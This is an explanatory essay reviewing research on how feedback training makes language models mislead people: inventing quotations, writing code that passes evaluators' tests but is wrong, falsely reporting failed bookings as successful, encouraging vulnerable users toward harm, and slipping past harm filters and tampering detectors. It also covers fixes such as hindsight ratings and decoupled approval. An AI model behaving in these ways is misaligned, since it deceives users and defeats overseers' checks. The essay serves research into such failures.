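A sycophantic answer relies on a belief the user already holds. A policy can also earn a high rating by giving a wrong answer that looks right to a judge who had no opinion on the question, or by talking the judge into something she will then rate highly. Two experiments from 2024 looked for these effects. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, using raters who never talked to the model. Williams and colleagues trained models on the ratings that simulated users gave to their own conversations with the models.

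### Three minutes with a long article

Wen and colleagues also used a reading task, in which a model answered questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens each. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had received the most votes from earlier readers. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

The policies for both tasks were 7-billion-parameter models first trained to imitate human answers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they used the substitute reward based on the two simplest tests.

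Real people judged the models only after training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork and kept the 35 who did well enough in a practice round. Each had three minutes to look at the article, the question and the model's argument and decide which answer was correct. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions per task, from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Nobody saw the same question twice.

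| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

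People approved the answers more often after RLHF, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the row, made more mistakes after RLHF than before, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result either. They also tried just as hard. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But there were only ten programmers, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

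### How the wrong answers became convincing

One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would gain money. Before RLHF, the model supported this with a general argument. Afterwards, it gave what looked like quotations from the article, with figures for how many billions of dollars open access would add to national economies. The evaluator agreed with the answer and mentioned the statistics as a reason.

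The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but evaluators found some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, its invented evidence was more convincing, and so were the real passages it chose to support wrong answers. Its arguments also became more consistent. The earlier version sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after RLHF they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. But it passed every test the evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's program failed the first one.

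The RLHF model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the code. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The training reward was based only on two tests and did not measure readability, so the model was not rewarded for confusing evaluators. Adjusting programs until they pass two tests may simply produce messy code, which can mislead evaluators even if the model did not learn to write it for that purpose.

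Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations, using a small classifier called a probe. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned a distinct, detectable behaviour, while the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

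### A rule in place of the judge

Wen and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they rewarded models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. This made the training resemble Go, where a rule determines the score.

They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that people approved increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't seem to make mistakes so convincing, and the choice of reward matters a lot.

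The comparison with the control is fairer for the programming task than for the reading task. In the reading task, the control's reward depended only on choosing the right answer, so the model got no practice at arguing well. Evaluators often found its explanations weak and said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. If the reward had also required good arguments, people might have approved more of the remaining mistakes, because those would have been well argued too.

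### The judge had not read the article

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the article, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

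The policy saw only the beginning of the article during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and in 88.6% of the training examples it judged that the shortened text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could mainly make the policy's arguments sound more convincing. When the researchers reran the original training, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and made up a case for it.

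They then ran a repaired version with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Both the policy and the reward model saw the whole article, and the policy reasoned before it answered. Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, replaced Llama 2 because it could read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text caused the original result. But when they tested the newer model and new prompts with the shortened articles, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. Such a fall is what they mean by reward hacking. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the older prompts.

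They also did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that people approved more wrong answers. A model can become more convincing however its accuracy changes. Even the repaired model got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether RLHF made its arguments for those answers more persuasive.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. They argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They add that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that they themselves never instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier experiment that supplied the human verdicts also withheld the article but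 gave its judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations. The original paper's text does not mention that the reward model lacked the article, although the article is missing from the inputs listed in an appendix.

Given this critique, the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally give both the policy and its judge the text that a question is about. The results still show what can happen when the judge can't check the answer. Lang and colleagues, who developed the theory of partly informed raters, call the experiment the closest work to their own. In the final test, a policy trained to please a judge without the article also misled evaluators who had it, at least when they had only three minutes.

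The programming results are more reliable. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off for length, and a 384-token output limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the task with the problems fixed.

The critics also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also worked on the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and the critics distinguish paid annotators from users, whose feedback they consider a clearer danger. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on the reading experiment. It argues that rewards based on human feedback can make a model indifferent to the truth, which leads to empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (true but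 misleading statements). A rater who checks only for false statements would miss some of these.

### Users who rate their own conversations

Williams and colleagues wanted to imitate a company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, improves it and releases it again. Their training loop works as follows:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, who rate its responses.
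2. The researchers add up the ratings in each conversation and select the conversations with the highest and lowest totals.
3. Every response in a high-scoring conversation becomes a good example, and every response in a low-scoring one becomes a bad example.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes the good examples more probable and the bad ones less probable.
5. The new model returns to the first step.

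KTO needs only single responses marked as good or bad, while standard RLHF needs comparisons between responses. Because each response takes its label from the whole conversation, an early response gets credit for what the user does later. A model can so learn to give advice that leads to a good label only after the user acts on it.

The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all test situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

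| Setting | Situation | Model responses | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or gambling | 1 | To encourage the user |
| Booking | A booking fails, and only the model sees the error message | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | 2 | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
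| Politics | The user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, because KTO explores only by random sampling and the starting model rarely did anything harmful. The behaviours seem to have grown from small differences between acceptable responses, with each round favouring slightly more permissive ones.

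In the booking setting, the simulated user tends to give a low rating when the model admits that something went wrong. She can't see the error, so a false confirmation earns a high rating. A real customer would presumably rate the conversation differently after arriving at the airport without a ticket, but the training doesn't collect ratings that late.

The advice setting is less realistic, because simulated users who try the harmful thing always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that some real people would enjoy it too, at least in the short term, and that a model might learn to recognise those people.

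### Finding the vulnerable users

In the first round of experiments, all users gave gameable feedback, meaning that harmful or deceptive responses could win their approval. This is plausible in the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but much less plausible in the therapy setting, where many people who want to stop gambling would not give good feedback to a chatbot that encouraged them to continue.

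Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups and gave each user a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep in its memory. The vulnerable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. One describes an IT manager who is trying to stop smoking and tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. The other users' profiles described independent people who made their own decisions. In the simulated feedback, vulnerable users rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice.

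Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one example, the same trained model responded differently to two users who differed only in their character traits. In a further test, the model also learned to use traits other than gullibility that distinguished the groups.

Every profile in these experiments gave a reliable clue to how the user would rate the response. Real users give less consistent clues, and people who seem dependent may still reject bad advice. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify a small group of users when it has reliable clues, but not how well it would identify them from an ordinary conversation.

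Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even the models trained entirely on gameable feedback often scored about the same as before training, and the model that had learned to target the vulnerable 2% of users showed no difference. This may be because a model that harms every vulnerable user and nobody else behaves badly in only 2% of conversations, so its score would barely change even on a test with the same mix of users. The public tests were also not built around users like these, so they may not have included the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

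Mixing ordinary safety data into the training made this worse. When up to 75% of the training examples came from public safety datasets, the model still learned to encourage vulnerable users, but its test scores improved. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The researchers also let one therapy model write down its reasoning before answering, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. In rare cases, it openly described a harmful aim. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these results can't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But they suggest that a developer can't rely on the model's reasoning to correct its harmful advice.

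### The filter stopped the lies but not the steering

An outsider should often be able to tell that a conversation is a bad example, even if the user liked it. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check conversations before training and discard the harmful ones. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that kept the rejected conversations as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

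In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage the user from booking, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often let this through, presumably because a remark about the weather looks harmless on its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user gives a false confirmation 8 points, a conversation that leads her to postpone the trip 6, and an honest report of the error 3. Training on the ratings alone favours the lie. If a filter removes every lie, training favours steering her into postponing, which still scores higher than the honest report. Training favours the honest report only if the filter recognises both the lie and the steering, or if the user rates the honest report higher.

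The filter failed in a different way in the therapy and politics settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised harmful responses well and removed most of them, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. These examples were individually acceptable, yet they formed a pattern that the filter would have rejected.

A filter therefore acts as another judge, and the policy learns to produce responses that both pass the filter and please the user. In Go, a second referee applying the same rules would give the agent nothing new to exploit.

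### What each judge accepted

| | Wen and colleagues' raters | Williams and colleagues' users |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 45 real people, after training | Language models, during training |
| What the policy knew about the judge | Nothing | Whatever the user's profile and messages revealed |
| What the judge could check | The article or the program, for a few minutes | Only the conversation |
| What the judge did | Approved wrong answers | Approved lies and harmful advice, gave up a booking, or tried something harmful |

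The raters judged only answers, so they could be wrong only about those. The simulated users also had plans that the model could change, which gave it more ways to raise its reward, including some that involved no false statement.

Neither experiment trained a policy on rewards from real people. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but the training reward came from substitutes for people, and the policy never interacted with the evaluators it misled. Williams and colleagues' users supplied the reward directly, but they were language models instructed on what to like. A trick that works on Llama-3-8B-Instruct may not work on a person. Williams and colleagues considered a test with real users too costly and possibly unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' results as a conservative estimate, reasoning that users should be easier to exploit than annotators. The later problems with the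 reading task weaken that support.

The models were also small by current standards. The effects appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models as well, including one with 27 billion parameters, but none of these models is close to today's strongest. The conversations were short, too. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They think better algorithms would change this but have not shown it.

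More recent evidence about real users comes from Meta's training on heart reactions and OpenAI's GPT-4o update. In both cases, the models became warmer or more flattering after the reward changed. Neither case shows a chatbot learning to pick out vulnerable people or to lie about a task. Research on persuasion comes closer to measuring how far newer models can change what people believe and do.

### Training models to persuade people

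In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, each instructed to persuade them on a political issue. In part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a response would change someone's belief. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 responses at every turn and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

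This reward model explicitly gave the highest score to the response most likely to change the listener, which an influence incentive does by accident. In tests on real people, using it to select responses from two open Llama models increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o without the reward model. With models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations had no significant effect.

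Giving the model people's initial opinions, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. Williams and colleagues may have found targeting because their two groups of users wanted opposite things, while the same facts about a political issue may persuade most people. The 2025 experiments also measured changes in opinion rather than ratings, and a user may give a high rating to a response that doesn't change her mind.

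Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. However, they also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

### Models against expert persuaders

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Oxford and other universities have since compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with people skilled at persuasion. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation, and nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

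| Human persuaders | Change in listeners' opinions | Models' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, prepared for an average of eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind.

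The average model reply had 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, this number closely tracked how far opinions moved.

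Models could also change what people did. In the last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers from a fundraising firm increased it by 7 pence. The stakes were small, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either when they offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. Changes of opinion also faded. After five to ten months, the models' average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

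A model's ability to persuade does not show that RLHF made it persuasive. The researchers instructed these models to persuade and told them which strategy to use. They did not test the same models before RLHF or train them on the listeners' reactions. The models had learned from huge amounts of human writing, and larger models in the 2025 study tended to persuade better. Speed clearly mattered too, and a model doesn't need RLHF to write quickly.

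RLHF might still contribute. In the 2025 study, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size changed opinions by 11.8 and 8.6 points, so their later training must have made a difference. OpenAI has not published enough about that training to show whether human ratings were responsible.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Unlike these listeners, raters are often expected to check facts, but raters who responded in the same way would reward answers for containing many claims, whether or not the claims were true. To find out how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to exploit this, researchers would have to repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison with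 a current model, give the policy and its judge the full text, and count how many wrong answers people approve before and after training.

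## Separating judging from interacting

Williams and colleagues' simulated users talked to the model, decided what to do and supplied the reward. Developers can separate these roles by having someone other than the user judge the responses, letting the user see the outcome before judging, or asking for a judgment of a response other than the one the model sent. Each change blocks some ways of influencing the judge but has a drawback and leaves other ways open.

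### Someone else judges

If the user who thinks that muscle can turn into fat also rates the answers, he may well choose the one that agrees with him because he thinks it is true. Shapira and colleagues call this self-agreement. In author-coupled labelling, people rate answers to their own prompts, so a rater whose prompt expresses a false belief normally holds that belief. An independent rater may hold it too, but often won't. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters.

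Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time, and people who don't hold it choose it 45% of the time. If 20% of independent raters hold the belief, they choose agreement in

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 45% = 50%

of comparisons, and the reward model learns no preference either way. The table starts from 30% agreement and uses an optimization strength of k = 5, as in the earlier worked example.

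| Who rates | Raters choose agreement | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompt | 70% | 97% |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom hold the belief | 50% | 30% |
| Independent raters, 80% of whom hold the belief | 65% | 90% |
| Independent raters, 20% of whom hold the belief, but who also like supportive answers | 62% | 83% |

Independent raters help a great deal with an unusual mistake and very little with a common one. The last row assumes that raters who know better still choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also mention that a rater may see that the user is wrong and still prefer the answer that spares the user's feelings. Hiring a separate rater doesn't remove that preference.

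No direct test of the conjecture seems to exist. Shapira and colleagues' experiments used public reward models that were already trained, and did not compare ways of labelling. The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a much stronger preference for agreeing with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena's votes than in Anthropic's data. In both datasets, people rated answers to their own prompts, so author coupling can't explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the effect depends on the mix of claims, users and instructions to raters.

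A proper test would have authors and outsiders rate the same pairs of answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings. Both kinds of rating can be collected. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a dataset in which people rated conversations they had just had, and three outsiders rated the same conversations as if they had been the users. But the dataset was built to study stylistic similarity, not agreement with false beliefs.

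Outsiders may be stricter judges. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives, and people in that position are unlikely to be neutral about being told they were right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests that outsiders may notice flattery more readily because they are not the ones being flattered. However, its participants all rated other people's conversations, so the study does not compare their ratings with those of the people who were flattered.

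### What an outsider doesn't know

The person who wrote a prompt knows what she needed, but an outside judge has to guess, and guessing gets harder as the request becomes more personal. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, reports that human judges agreed on the better answer about 94% of the time for ordinary prompts, but only 58% of the time, excluding ties, for personalized ones. The second figure varied widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The paper's explanation is that judges of personalized prompts had to read longer answers, keep track of more requirements and take the view of a user whose preferences they might not share.

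*Substance over Style* (2025) found something similar with coaching chatbots. Users and human experts agreed most on fairly objective questions, such as whether the chatbot had helped to set a goal. They agreed least on questions from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling in which much depends on how the client feels. An outsider can't easily tell, for example, whether a plan encouraged the client.

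Developers can't make up for this just by looking for raters who agree with one another. Language models acting as judges still agreed about 92% of the time on the personalized prompts in *From Feelings to Metrics*, but they may have made the same guesses about the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a related problem with human raters, who may develop the same bias when they work under the same conditions. A check for disagreement will then miss that bias.

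A separate rater makes it much harder for the policy to tailor its answers to its judge, but the policy can still learn what convinces raters in general, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

### The verdict comes later

A customer asks a shop's chatbot for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. It recommends one, and she buys it and gives the chatbot five stars. When the television arrives, it doesn't have 8K. Her rating was based on an expectation the chatbot had created. Unlike Lang and colleagues' rater, who sees only part of what the model did, she had read the whole conversation, but she gave her rating before she could see what she had bought.

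Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating after she has found out. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) · EU(s, z)

Here s is the state of the world, including whether the television has 8K, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU is her expected utility given both. In the foresight value, b is her belief about the world. In the hindsight value, P comes from a world model, a separate model that predicts outcomes without using the conversation. Her state of mind affects both values because it determines what she buys, but only the foresight value also depends on how good she believes the purchase is.

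If she is 95% sure that the television has 8K, and utility is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A world model that includes the specification gives −1, because the television doesn't have 8K. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by lying to her, but this can't raise the world model's value.

Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and unfair to customers, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcomes. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

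1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer chooses one of three options or buys nothing.
3. The world model shows the customer the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K.
4. The customer, now knowing the outcome, compares this store's service with another's.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

The experiments used three settings, in which customers shopped for goods, chose a restaurant or picked an online course. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. Every option had a price and eight features, which could be present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot saw the full list, so the customer had to ask it about the options. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the judge and the world model, while two smaller Llama models served as chatbots. Each setting supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

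Utility depends on what the customer needs and what she buys. It is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the feature she requires. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price she pays. If she requires 8K and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

### More satisfied and worse off

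In the shopping setting, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell. The table shows the final results for the Llama-2-7B chatbot, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard algorithm for training a policy against a reward model, and DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
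|---|---|---|
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Buying an unsuitable item is the only outcome with negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they had asked for, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while training on hindsight ratings raised utility.

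The chatbots trained on hindsight were more honest about features, though a utility of 0.18 is still far from the maximum of 1. Their satisfaction scores were also much lower, and a company that judges its chatbot by ratings might not accept that. Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B's average score for avoiding made-up claims rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop. The change in sycophancy was small.

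Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of the Llama-3-8B chatbot with 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about features and prices, decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
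|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a developer could not have used them to tell which chatbot was better. Hindsight training also barely worsened people's first impressions in this study. But people were shopping for features that the researchers had assigned to them, in only ten scenarios, and with chatbot replies that the researchers had generated in advance. The results show that people notice a false claim about a product once somebody points it out, but are weaker evidence about advice whose outcomes are harder to judge.

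### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that prediction errors matter less than they seem to, because the world model doesn't take the conversation as input and the chatbot therefore gains nothing by trying to mislead it. Their results partly support this. When they used the small chatbot's own model to predict outcomes, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still well above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

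But the chatbot still influences what the user does, and if the world model overrates the results of some decisions, the chatbot can get more reward by steering people towards them. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, simulated users who tried the harmful thing always enjoyed it, so showing them the outcome before they rated the chatbot would have made the harmful advice look better. There is little room for this kind of error in predicting whether a television has 8K, but the results of taking up gambling or leaving a job are much harder to simulate.

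They also take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from looking only N steps ahead is at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 9 when the judge sees nothing beyond the conversation, about 1.1 at 20 steps and under 0.05 at 50. A long enough view therefore brings the judge close to the full result, but the proof assumes that she sees those later steps accurately.

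Hindsight ratings also depend on what the judge learns. In most of the experiments, a buyer found out about her own purchase but not about the alternatives. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. She got the racks she wanted and couldn't tell that she had overpaid, so her rating couldn't reflect the chatbot's false claim. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their ratings wouldn't penalize a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

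A later judgment also comes from a person the conversation may have changed. For example, the shopper still wants 8K when the television arrives, and Bob, once converted, approves of having been shown conspiracy theories.

### The judge rates a different action

Developers can also keep the same judge and timing but change what the judge rates. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and might learn to make her easier to satisfy instead of becoming more useful. They study a simpler version, in which an agent can tamper with its feedback signal.

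The feedback they use is approval. A supervisor rates an action by how good she expects its overall consequences to be, so the agent needs to maximize only the approval of its next action. Training normally uses her rating of the action the agent has just carried out. If that action also corrupts the rating, training reinforces it. Decoupled approval breaks this link:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
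2. It samples two actions independently from the same policy, an action a to carry out and an action k to ask about.
3. It carries out a, which leads to the next state s′.
4. The supervisor rates k, and the agent receives the rating d, which s′ may have corrupted.
5. Training changes the probability of k according to d. It doesn't use d to reinforce a.

With policy gradients, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly, the update is

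θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the size of the step, and the last factor is the direction that makes k more probable.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Under decoupled approval, with each action sampled half the time, the scores are as follows.

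| Action the supervisor rates | Score if the agent works | Score if the agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering still inflates the ratings, but it inflates both actions' ratings equally. Working keeps its true advantage of 1.

Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally for corruption that adds the same amount whatever action the supervisor is rating. If δ(s, k) is her true approval and c(s′) is the corruption, the average update is

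E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product of two averages because the agent sampled k independently of a, and so of s′. The average of ∇ log π is zero because probabilities always add up to one. The corruption therefore drops out, and the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered, whether or not the supervisor recognizes the tampering.

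### Apples and movable blocks

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
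|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action and prefers the one with the highest estimate. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, which the agent maximized one step at a time. Agents trained on approval tampered when they came across a block but didn't go looking for one. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced the rate to that of an agent with secure feedback, which presumably bumped into the blocks occasionally by accident.

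The detector worked perfectly on recordings of an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and got past it in 46% of episodes. Williams and colleagues' models similarly learned to get past the filter used on them.

The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task with secure feedback, not from a person. Training took about 100 million steps, and a human supervisor could not give that many ratings. She would also find decoupled ratings harder to give, because she can watch what happens after rating an action that the agent carried out but has to imagine the result of one that it only proposed.

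The guarantee also depends on tampering affecting every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise only their own ratings, break this assumption. If tampering adds 10 to a rating only when the supervisor is rating tampering, and the policy tampers with probability p, then tampering scores an average of 10p, compared with 1 for working. Training discourages tampering when p is below 10% and encourages it when p is higher. Decoupling may therefore still help if such actions are rare to begin with, as Uesato and colleagues suspect.

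### Forecasts instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also have the agent maximize one step at a time, but without asking about a separate action. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The policy maximizes

r_now(s, a) + r_forecast(s, a)

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. She makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds up the rewards that actually follow.

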